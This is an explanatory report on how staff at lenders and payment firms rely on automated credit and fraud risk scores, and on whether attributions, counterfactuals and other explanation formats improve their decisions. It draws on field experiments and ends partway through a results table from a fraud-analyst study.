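# How staff in financial institutions trust automated risk scores, and what the format of an explanation changes

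## How risk scores reach staff, and what it means to trust them well

A credit score is a statistical estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Payment firms use a similar estimate, the fraud score, to judge how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. Both scores are widespread largely because of the number of decisions firms have to make. American households opened 189.6 million new credit accounts in the twelve months to the end of 2020 (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*), and no lender could pay employees to judge every application from scratch. More than 90% of top lenders use the FICO score in their decisions.

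In many of these decisions, a loan officer (used here for anyone who assesses applications, including underwriters) or a fraud analyst sees a risk output, which may be a probability, a band or a recommendation, then looks at the case and decides whether to follow the output. Staff could add up the points in older scoring models by hand, but they can't do that with a neural network or a forest of 140 decision trees, so firms have begun to attach explanations to the scores. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) lists the pressures behind this: people inside the firm distrust outputs they cannot account for, supervisors want to inspect the models, and customers may have a right to reasons. Researchers disagree about whether explanations also help staff make better decisions.

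### From application to decision

Marta Lind, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a €15,000 loan. Procedures differ between lenders, but the steps usually follow roughly this order. Marta enters her income, rent, job and debts in a form, alone or with a branch employee. The bank's system fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. The system then applies some fixed rules, such as a minimum age and income, and computes the model's input variables, called features. Marta's include debt payments that take up 42% of her income, a missed payment eight months ago, and nine years with the same employer.

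The model uses the features to compute a probability of default, which is 20% for Marta. Lenders choose how to define default. Davis and colleagues used a public data set of 10,459 home-equity credit lines from the company behind the FICO score. In it, a borrower counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind at least once in 24 months. The bank sets thresholds to turn the probability into a decision. Suppose that this bank approves automatically below 10%, declines automatically above 30%, and sends everything in between to an officer, with a recommendation to approve up to 15% and to decline beyond that. Marta's file goes to an officer with a recommendation to decline.

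A simple threshold can classify most borrowers correctly. On the home-equity data, a single cut-off on a bureau-style risk score was right for 70.7% of borrowers, compared with 74.75% for the best neural network. About half the borrowers in that data set are bad risks, far more than in an ordinary loan book, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but give little idea of a bank's actual error rate.

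The officer now has the risk output, the form, and perhaps some payslips, and can phone Marta. A call might reveal that the missed payment fell in the week when she changed banks and a standing order failed. Knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put in a data field, like this, is called soft information. The officer then follows the recommendation or departs from it, and often has to write down why. If the bank refuses her, Marta can expect reasons. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires lenders to be able to disclose up to four factors that hurt a rejected applicant's score. If the bank approves her, it finds out over the following years whether she pays. It never finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid, so an officer's mistaken refusals leave almost no trace in the records.

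A payment firm's system scores a transaction for fraud in a fraction of a second, then lets it through, blocks it or queues it for an analyst, who may have a few minutes for each alert. Fraud is also rare, which changes what it means to follow the system. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 of these along with 1% of the honest ones. The analyst faces 1,089 alerts, of which 999 are false. An analyst who clears eleven out of twelve alerts is then doing the job properly, since an alert is closer to a request for a second look than to a recommendation. Feedback tends to come faster than in lending, because a customer with a blocked card calls the firm, while a loan can take years to go bad. *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools* (Hadji Misheva, Jaggi and colleagues, 2021) reports, from interviews in Swiss finance, that fraudsters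 adapt to whatever stops them. An analyst's well-founded confidence in a fraud model can therefore be out of date within months.

### Trust, reliance and override

Researchers try to distinguish trust from reliance, though everyday speech often treats them as the same. In *Trust in automation*, the review from which most later work takes its vocabulary, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output when making a decision. An override is a staff decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

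Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. An officer who distrusts a model may still follow it because each override takes twenty minutes of paperwork. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) warn in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that confusing trust with reliance can lead researchers to faulty conclusions. Those who use only questionnaires may wrongly predict that people will use a system, and those who log only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. The paper cites an older experiment in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link in an experiment outside finance, with a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied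 on an AI system and how often they took its advice. That still leaves about 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and their examples show that both also occur outside banks. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

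Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See add two refinements that matter in lending. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's capability; an officer who trusts an excellent model and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. A model may do well on salaried applicants and badly on the self-employed, or do well until interest rates jump. An officer with a single opinion of the score will trust it too much in some files and too little in others.

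Statisticians use the word "calibrated" in another sense, which causes confusion. They call a score calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 applicants it rates at a 20% risk default. Staff can still trust a score in the wrong cases even if it is perfectly calibrated in this sense.

### One applicant in six formats

The explanation format is the form in which staff see the reasons for a risk output. Here is Marta's result in six forms. The bare probability and the traffic light contain no reasons and serve as the baseline.

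| Format | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare probability | Probability of default: 20% |
| Traffic light | Amber |
| Reason list | 1. High debt payments relative to income. 2. Missed payment in the past year. |
| Feature attribution | Base risk 12%; debt +9 points; missed payment +4; job tenure −5; result 20% |
| Counterfactual | With debt payments at 30% of income instead of 42%, the estimate would have been 14% and the recommendation "approve". |
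| Narrative | "Ms Lind's risk is above average, mainly because debt payments take up 42% of her income. A missed payment eight months ago adds to the concern. Her nine years with one employer partly offset it." |

The traffic light shows a few bands in place of the exact score. In Marta's example, an 11% applicant and a 29% applicant look the same. This loses detail, but one German lending process uses such a light, and there is a theory of when fewer bands lead to better decisions. The reason list ranks factors by importance without giving amounts. Such lists usually name only adverse factors, so Marta's nine years in one job don't appear. The counterfactual shows how far she is from the cutoff but leaves out everything that did not need to change.

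The narrative contains hardly anything that the attribution lacks, although it looks like the richest of the six. A template or a language model can write it from the same four numbers. It adds connecting words, and these can mislead. The phrase "mainly because" reads like a claim about Marta's life, while "+9" reads like a line in a calculation.

### Where the numbers in an attribution come from

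A feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. In the additive form that most tools use, the shares obey

f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

where f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is a base value, and φᵢ is the share of feature i. The base value is the prediction for somebody about whom the model has no information, in practice often the average over a set of past applicants. For Marta, 12 + 9 + 4 − 5 = 20.

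SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, calculates such shares using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The procedure starts at the base value, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order can matter. For example, revealing Marta's debt first might raise the estimate by 8 points, from 12% to 20%, while revealing it after the missed payment raises the estimate by 10, from 15% to 25%, because the model assigns the two together more risk than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP averages over all possible orders. Three features have six orders, and debt comes before the missed payment in half of them, so debt gets 9 points. The missed payment gets 4, the average of 3 and 5. Job tenure lowers the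 estimate by 5 in any order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has three properties at once: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes never loses share. An exact calculation would have to consider more than eight million subsets of the 23 features in the home-equity data, so software uses approximations.

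LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many artificial applicants around Marta, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the applicants who resemble her most. The formula's coefficients are local slopes, which show how fast the estimate changes near Marta as each feature changes. Multiplying a coefficient by the feature's value gives that feature's contribution. The contributions may not add up exactly to the model's score, and because the sampling is random, two runs can give slightly different answers. The artificial applicants can also have impossible combinations of features. When Davis and colleagues drew 5,000 of them by the original procedure, 1,656 had more credit lines 90 days overdue than 60 days overdue. Drawing the features jointly, with their correlations, cut this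 to 655. With that change, the linear formula and the neural network put 1,935 of 1,973 test borrowers in the same class, but for the other 38, an officer would have read reasons for the opposite classification.

Even a correct calculation depends on choices that the officer never sees. One is the 12% used for comparison. If the bank compared Marta with approved customers instead, whose average risk might be 6%, the shares would have to add up to 14 points instead of 8. Another choice is how to treat a feature as "unknown". Software can fill in values from random applicants or values typical of people who otherwise resemble Marta. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent of each other, which debt and missed payments hardly are. The same survey cites a comparison of six attribution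 methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two vendors could therefore rank the reasons for the same applicant's score differently without either making an error.

All these numbers describe the model, not why people default. A model picks up whatever goes together with default in past data, and an attribution measures how much the model uses each pattern. Sarpong and Commey note that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about the data that people seldom state and that seldom hold. In the home-equity network, for example, the most important feature was the number of months since the borrower's latest request for new credit. Small and large values lowered the estimated risk, while middling ones raised it. An officer who took this for a cause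 would have to advise some applicants to request more credit. The distinction also matters for overrides. The 4 points for Marta's missed payment measure how a mark in her file affected the model's score. They don't show whether a failed standing order makes anyone likelier to default, and the officer who made the telephone call is better placed to judge that.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would flip the result, without assigning shares. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A program searches for such a change while keeping the other inputs fixed, and it needs only to run the model on altered cases. Usually several changes would work, and Wachter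 and colleagues suggest that a varied handful may help people more than the single nearest one, because people can't change some inputs, such as age. Like an attribution, a counterfactual neither requires nor provides causal knowledge. If Marta cleared her card debt with an unrecorded loan from her brother, her score would improve even though her finances had not.

An attribution is also easy to misread as a counterfactual. In the example above, debt has 9 points, but without the debt information Marta would be at 10%, not the 11% that subtracting those points gives. This is because debt's effect depends on what else the model has already taken into account. The gap is small here, but it grows as features interact more.

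### Officers, validators, regulators and applicants

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help applicants understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change next time. Counterfactuals suit the last aim well. Davis and colleagues generated them for 99% of the borrowers in their test set, using constraints from industry experts to keep the suggestions realistic. Regulators ask about the whole portfolio, including whether the model treats groups fairly and behaves sensibly in unusual conditions. In one of Davis and colleagues' stress tests, the network estimated a 75% chance of default for an applicant with no credit record. Validators, the employees who check a model before and during its use, need to see whether its accuracy comes from real patterns or from noise.

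Attribution tools developed closely around that kind of technical checking. Hadji Misheva and colleagues held seven interviews with Swiss financial firms, speaking to eleven engineers, managers, lawyers and risk experts. Interviewees reported that mainly model developers used SHAP and LIME, to test robustness, and that the tools were of little use to people without a technical role. None of the interviewees was a loan officer, which is fairly typical of this literature, where other people guess what loan officers need.

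Marta wants to know how to get the loan, and the validator wants to know whether the model is sound overall, but the officer has to judge whether the model is wrong about this particular file. None of the six formats shows that directly. Davis and colleagues come closest with a further suggestion, to show the officer past borrowers whose attributions resemble the applicant's, along with what happened to them.

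### Two officers with the same override rate

An invented example shows why counting overrides is not enough to judge how well staff trust a model. The model recommends a decision on each of 100 applications and is right on 85. Two officers, Ruiz and Becker, handle the same 100 files, and each overrides ten recommendations. Each decision is yes or no, so an override corrects a wrong recommendation but turns a right one into an error.

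| | Ruiz | Becker |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Model errors corrected | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2 | 8 |
| Model errors followed (over-reliance) | 7 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 2 of 85 | 8 of 85 |
| Correct decisions in the end | 91 | 79 |

Ruiz and Becker override the model equally often, but their calibration is opposite. Ruiz's overrides lead to six more correct decisions than the model would have made alone, and Becker's lead to six fewer. A manager who saw only their override rates could not tell them apart. Ten overrides chosen at random would correct 1.5 errors on average and spoil 8.5 right answers, leaving 78 correct decisions out of 100, one fewer than Becker's total.

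The count treats all mistakes as equal, but banks do not. Suppose a default costs ten times what a good loan earns. An officer who turns approvals into refusals then breaks even when only one in eleven of those borrowers would have defaulted, so some of Becker's "spoiled" answers might be worth the lost earnings. The example also assumes that somebody knows the right answer in all 100 cases. That is possible in an experiment but mostly not with bank records, because a bank never observes how its rejected applicants would have paid.

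Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice in the right cases. They point out that two popular measures, how often people agree with the advice and how often they switch to it, cannot show whether agreeing or switching was warranted. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so evidence about professionals is limited.

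A stricter way to count over-reliance considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when either the person or the system starts out wrong. A person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the wrong advice, and a person who was wrong can accept the right advice or reject it. An officer who would have made the model's mistake unaided therefore does not count as over-reliant. This method requires a record of the officer's opinion before seeing the score, which a bank does not have if it puts the score at the top of the file.

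Staff can also improve their totals without improving their judgement. Becker could go from 79 to 85 by never overriding the score again, without learning which files are risky. Something similar may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which, judging by its task, also appears to be outside lending. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

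Researchers disagree about what would turn Becker into Ruiz. Some hold that a good explanation lets the officer check the model's reasons against what he knows, which helps him catch its errors. Others hold that the same explanation mainly reassures him, making him more comfortable with the score but no better at deciding when to follow it. A third group would drop the explanation and show a simpler score, such as one of a few bands or a position above or below a cutoff, because they think this gives him more reason to use his own knowledge of the borrower. Still others think that what the screen shows matters less than the officer's working conditions, because his role, the bank's rules on overrides and who is held responsible for a bad loan determine what he does with any score.

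## The case that explanations help staff catch the model's errors

An officer who sees only "20%" and a recommendation to decline has very little to check. If his own opinion of Marta differs from the model's, he can't tell which is mistaken. If the screen also shows that her missed payment contributes 4 points, he knows which part of the estimate to discount after the phone call about the failed standing order. He can also see that discounting it brings her close to the 15% limit for a recommendation to approve. People who favour explanations think this kind of checking can make an officer and a model more accurate together than either is alone. This can work even if the officer is no better than the model at judging credit, as long as he recognises some of its errors.

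The best evidence for this view comes from two papers by overlapping research teams, in which loan evaluators judged applications in the field. Evidence from working loan staff is rare, so these results deserve a lot of attention. In both papers, though, the benefit of explanations depended on how much else the evaluators knew about the borrower.

### Rich and limited information, with and without reasons

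In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) gave evaluators either limited or rich information about the borrower, and either showed or hid the algorithm's rationale, the main factors behind its recommendation. In each of the four conditions, the evaluator first decided alone, then saw the recommendation, then made a final decision. Lu describes this sequence on his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. The team could then compare the evaluator's own decision, the algorithm's and the joint one.

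The researchers gave credit both for approving the right applicants and for refusing the right ones. By this measure, the joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of the journal issue that includes the paper, reports this gain in all four conditions.

Showing the rationale increased the advantage of the joint decisions when the file contained rich information, but reduced it when information was limited. One plausible reason is that an evaluator with a thin file has little to test the stated reasons against, and may simply find them persuasive.

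In an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. Disclosure did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective. The joint decisions refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant increase in loans to people who later defaulted. Lu attributes this to targeted corrections, not a change in overall approval standards. If evaluators had merely become more lenient, they would also have refused fewer good borrowers, but they would probably have approved more bad ones.

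When the interviewer in the same article asked how the team had encouraged disagreement, Lu answered that they had varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main signals. The article's opening instead gives the impression that loan officers did better because someone "encouraged" them to evaluate the recommendations critically. A bank that relied on the opening might send its staff a memo urging scepticism, which could well produce more overrides without making them any more likely to be right.

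Lu and three colleagues tested a nudge that was closer to encouragement in a separate microlending experiment, which *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* lists as under review. The nudge presented evaluators as the primary authority over the decision. The evaluators processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, but all the researchers report about the decisions is that they got no worse.

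### How a contradiction leads to an override

Wang, Zhang and Lu attribute the well-aimed overrides to what they call algorithm self-contradiction, where the factors in the rationale seem inconsistent with one another. In an example invented for this report, an evaluator has already decided to approve an applicant, Arun, when she sees that the algorithm recommends refusing him. The rationale lists three main factors: a good record with other lenders, a small loan relative to his income, and frequent visits to a hospital. The first two favour lending, so the refusal must rest largely on the hospital visits. She checks the file for anything relevant to the visits and finds that Arun works at a hospital. The algorithm has probably treated his commute as a sign of illness, so she overrides it. If all three factors had pointed towards refusal and fitted the rest of the file, she would have had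 much less reason to keep to her first decision.

There is a statistical reason to expect more errors when the factors behind a model's score conflict. Suppose a model puts two applicants at 20%, from a base of 12%. For the first, a single factor adds 8 points. For the second, one factor adds 40 points and another removes 32. If each of these amounts is typically off by a tenth of its size, and the errors are independent, the first estimate will typically be off by 0.8 points and the second by about 5 (the square root of 4² + 3.2²). The second applicant's correct figure would then lie below the 15% cutoff about one time in six. A screen that shows only the score gives 20% for both. Errors in real models rarely follow such a simple pattern, and Wang, Zhang and Lu may measure contradiction differently, but the example shows how an attribution can contain information about reliability that the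 score lacks.

In line with this reasoning, Lu and Zhang suggest in *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) that the machine decide borderline cases and that people re-examine cases whose features show no consistent pattern. Marta's bank does nearly the opposite. It sends officers the files with middling scores, whether or not their features show a consistent pattern.

Conflict among the algorithm's own reasons is a better sign of a possible error than disagreement with the evaluator. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that differences in how the algorithm and the evaluator made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve their joint decisions. In a field experiment at a public employment service, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) found that counsellors made worse decisions when a SHAP explanation included a factor that conflicted with their prior beliefs. An officer convinced that self-employed people never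 repay will object to many explanations, and if the model is accurate, most of his objections will be wrong.

Knowing which inputs the model uses may also help staff. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to take the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when they had such information and too little when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. In lending, an officer who knows that the model has no field for a failed standing order would know that his phone call adds information. A bank could tell him this once, in training, without generating an explanation for each applicant.

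Even with a good cue, an officer can override too often. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that disagreement had a sizeable but nonlinear effect on the value of working together, and Lu says that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Ruiz's example shows why one would expect this. Ten overrides took Ruiz from 85 correct decisions to 91. Suppose those were the ten most suspicious recommendations, and Ruiz keeps overriding. The next ten overrides correct five errors and spoil five right answers, so the total stays at 91. The ten after that correct two errors and spoil eight right answers, which brings the total back to 85. Ruiz has now corrected every error the model made, but has made no more correct decisions than if he had always followed it.

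### Defaults at an Asian microlender

Lu and Zhang measured the benefit in defaults. They ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, in which they varied the amount of information, whether evaluators worked with the machine, and whether they saw explanations. An article from Lu's own business school, W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, describes the files. The short one had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The long one added about 60 more, many of which loan officers seldom see. They included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant went to cinemas, malls or hospitals. The article also gives default rates:

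| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, long file | 10.6% |
| AI alone, long file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with AI and explanations, long file | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the AI alone. The default rate is 7.5 points lower with the full combination than with evaluators alone, and the AI alone accounts for 5.4 of those points. The case for explanations rests on the other 2.1 points, which are about 40% of the defaults that remained under the AI.

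The result also depends on a comparison that the table leaves out. Lu and Zhang report in the paper's abstract that evaluators did not improve on the machine's performance when they had the long file without explanations, or explanations without the long file. They significantly reduced defaults below the machine's level only when they had both, so the result is hard to credit to human review alone. On this evidence, a lender that had evaluators review the algorithm's decisions with a long file but no explanations would have paid for the review without reducing defaults.

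The figures are probably not exact, because the business school's article gives the improvement from 10.6% to 3.1% as 7.3%, when the difference is 7.5 points. Rounding can't explain this, since rounding both rates to one decimal can shift the difference by at most 0.1 points. The 7.3 may come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between groups of applicants, or it may be a mistake. The abstract supports the direction of the last step and its statistical significance but contains no rates.

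Even so, a couple of percentage points in the default rate can matter a great deal in microlending. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) describes a leading Asian microlending platform, perhaps the same one, that lent for one to eight months at about 18% a year and counted a loan as in default once it was 90 days overdue. At 18% a year, a six-month loan earns roughly 9% of the amount lent. If the platform recovered nothing from defaulters and had no other costs, it would break even at a default rate of about 8%. At 10.6% it would lose money, at 5.2% it would earn about 3.3% of what it lent, and at 3.1% it would earn about 5.6%. Under these rough assumptions, lowering the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% by adding evaluators and explanations to the AI would raise profit per loan by about two thirds, before paying the evaluators.

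### Why a longer file might help

Lu and Zhang use dual-process theories to explain why explanations need a long file to be useful, even though 70 items might be expected to overwhelm people. These theories, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, distinguish quick, automatic judgement (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). An evaluator who works through one small loan after another can easily settle into quick judgement. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, the researchers took from earlier work the idea that people are pushed towards analysis by a task that feels difficult and by a good role model. The long file makes the task feel difficult, and the explanation serves as the role model by showing how the machine reached a decision from the same file. The evaluator then rethinks the case instead of just accepting or rejecting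 the recommendation.

Lu and Zhang support this with an analysis of how evaluators used the information. Evaluators spontaneously connected features they had just noticed with unused ones in the file, and these connections could correct the machine's mistakes. An example would be connecting Arun's hospital visits with his employer.

A simpler account could also produce this pattern of results, without any general increase in mental effort. An explanation gives the evaluator specific claims to check, and a long file gives her something to check them against. With 12 familiar items, she has probably already considered whatever the explanation mentions. The difference matters for anyone who designs these screens. If the benefit comes from effort, a lender could look for easier ways to make staff think, such as asking them to write a sentence before they decide. But such prompts would do little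 for an evaluator with a thin file if the benefit depends on having material to check against.

The result on gender is the clearest example of rethinking in the study. The AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, and because men play more than women, its decisions were biased. When evaluators had both the long file and the explanations, gender gaps shrank and accuracy rose. In this case, an explanation could show evaluators that the AI was using something as specific and questionable as gaming card purchases to decide who got a loan.

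The evaluators' own bias could explain part of this. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises another study, in which Lu and three colleagues found that human evaluators in microlending favoured female applicants, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about risk. If the AI's use of gaming data favoured men, mixing in the judgement of people who favour women would narrow the gap even if nobody thought any harder. But this offsetting should not need explanations, and it would not by itself make predictions more accurate. Lu and Zhang found that the long file and the explanations together brought about both changes, which gives some support to their interpretation.

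### Refused applicants and approval rates

A default rate covers only the loans that a lender makes, so the fall from 5.2% to 3.1% may not reflect much skill at finding the model's errors. Suppose the AI alone approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 31 of them default. Evaluators could bring the rate down to 3.1% by refusing only 13 of those 31. They could also do it by refusing 150 people, of whom 17 would have defaulted and 133 would have repaid. On the loan terms above, the first group of evaluators saves the lender the value of 13 loans. The second saves the value of 17 but gives up interest worth about 12, for a net gain of 5. Both groups would have a default rate of 3.1%, but only the first would have shown much skill at finding errors. Telling them apart requires approval rates as well as default rates. Lu's statement that approval standards did not shift is about the experiment in *The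 Power of Disagreement*, and may not hold for the default figures.

Wang, Zhang and Lu's measure deals with this problem because it also counts wrongful refusals. But a lender's ordinary records don't show which refusals were wrong. To find out, the lender can grant every loan in the sample regardless of what the evaluators decide, which is expensive but shows directly which refusals would have been wrong. Evaluators can instead judge old applications whose outcomes the lender already knows, but then the sample leaves out everyone the lender refused. Or a statistical model can estimate what refused applicants would have done, which may favour the algorithm if both learned from similar data. It is unclear from the public summaries of the research which method the team used, how many evaluators took part and how the team assigned them to conditions. The team has released replication files,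 so other researchers can examine these points.

The two papers may also describe a single experiment. Lu and Zhang co-wrote both, and both papers vary the amount of information and the presence of explanations, and acknowledge the same Chinese research grant. Wang, Zhang and Lu cite the other paper as a separate work, but researchers often publish several papers from one data set. Until someone establishes that the data are separate, it is safer not to treat one paper as a replication of the other.

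If the data are the same, the two papers' main results need reconciling. In one paper, people and the algorithm together beat the algorithm alone in all four conditions. In the other, they did so only when evaluators had both rich information and explanations. The papers' different measures could account for this, because an evaluator who overturns mistaken refusals of good applicants makes more correct decisions but may leave the default rate about the same. If so, staff can correct some wrongful refusals under many conditions, but need both a full file and the model's reasons to spot bad loans that the model would approve, which does seem harder. That is only one possible reading, and if the experiments were separate, the two papers' results conflict on what staff add when they have rich information and no explanation.

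Unlike staff at many lenders, the evaluators also made an initial decision before they saw the recommendation. A bank may put the score at the top of the file, and somebody who reads "decline" first may look through the file for confirmation, whereas somebody who has already chosen "approve" will notice a recommendation to refuse and want to know the reason. The order was the same in all four conditions, so it can't explain why disclosure helped in one and hurt in another. But it could explain part of the overall advantage over the algorithm, and a bank that copied the explanations without the initial decision might benefit less from them.

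The data are also several years old. Zhang was presenting results from the microloan experiment by July 2022, and papers for the journal's special issue were due in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched, so neither paper provides much evidence about explanations written by current language models. Language models have also begun to change the files that evaluators read. In a newer experiment, which *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* lists as under review, Lu, Zhang and two colleagues had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 microloan applications and varied the share of applicants who used a language model from none to 75%. When 60% to 75% used one, the applications became more alike and evaluators put in less effort. They refused more good borrowers without catching more bad ones. If explanations help mainly when the rest of the file is informative, they may become less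 useful as what applicants write reveals less about the applicants.

Explanations also reduced evaluators' resistance to the machine's recommendations, according to Hefei University of Technology's notice for Zhang's 2022 talk, *张颖婕* (2022). That helps when the machine is right, but an evaluator who resists less will also let more of its mistakes through unless the explanation exposes them. The microlender's evaluators had 70 items to check the reasons against, and they seem to have caught enough mistakes for the explanations to help overall. Experiments with fraud analysts, who have only minutes for each alert, give less reason to expect this.

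## The case that explanations reassure staff without improving decisions

A fraud analyst who sees a score of 560 out of 1,000 beside a payment may well feel surer of his decision if the screen also lists six reasons for the score. Some researchers think the list often achieves nothing else. Software computes the list, called a feature attribution, from the payment details and the model. The analyst already has the details and the score, so the list gives him no new facts about the payment. It can help only if it draws his attention to something he would have overlooked or misjudged. Otherwise he spends time reading it and makes the same decision with more confidence.

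The main evidence for this view comes from two experiments in which professional fraud analysts did roughly their normal job on real payments. A third experiment, with members of the public, suggests that explanations can also make decisions worse.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describe the earlier experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?*. Three analysts reviewed past payments to an online retailer and approved or declined each one. They saw only payments with middling scores, as they would at work. They worked first with the payment details alone, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. Each feature's contribution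 was calculated with LIME, TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, which follows a payment through the model's trees and credits each feature with the changes it makes to the estimate.

The analysts were right about 62.0% of payments when they saw only the payment details, 51.0% when they also saw the score, and 56.5% to 59.7% when an explanation was added, depending on the explanation method. Because the researchers had picked the payments so that half were fraudulent, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Accuracy therefore fell almost to chance with the score and partly recovered with explanations, but the recovery was not statistically significant.

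Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), who included several of the same researchers, thought this experiment was too far removed from the analysts' actual work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, they reran it with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but with payments the analysts had not seen before. The retailer's system approves most payments scoring below 500 and declines those above 617, and about 15% of the payments in between are fraudulent. The rerun kept that fraud rate, let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and used 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300. Two new conditions showed placebo explanations, whose reasons were unrelated to how the model had reached its score. The researchers also measured mistakes in money.

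### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $2,000 and a declined honest payment of $20 as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Their formula can be written as

PDR = [(β + δλ) × D + α × M] / [(1 + λ) × H]

where D is the total value of the honest payments that the analyst declines, M is the total value of the frauds that he approves, and H is the total value of all the honest payments. The other symbols describe the retailer's business:

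- λ = 3, because a customer's future purchases are worth about three times the present one.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a declined customer gives up on the purchase.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that a declined customer never comes back.
- α = 3, because a missed fraud costs the retailer three times its value. (The paper prints −3, but a minus sign would make missed frauds lower the regret.)

Declining an honest $100 payment therefore costs $80, which is half of the $100 plus a tenth of the $300 in future purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300. In a longer version of the paper, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) explain that these values came from the retailer's data and from talking to the analysts. The data could not show how often declined customers give up, so the researchers assumed that half of them do.

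Two hypothetical $100 payments, one honest and one fraudulent, show how regret differs from accuracy. The possible revenue is $400, from the honest customer's present and future purchases. An analyst who approves both payments loses $300, a regret of 75%. One who declines both loses $80, a regret of 20%. Their accuracy is the same, because each has made one mistake in two decisions. If the fraud had been for only $20, approving both would have cost $60, a regret of 15%, and would have been the better choice.

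### What changed when analysts saw reasons

The averages for each condition in the rerun were as follows.

| What analysts saw besides the payment details | Regret | Time per payment | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
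| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
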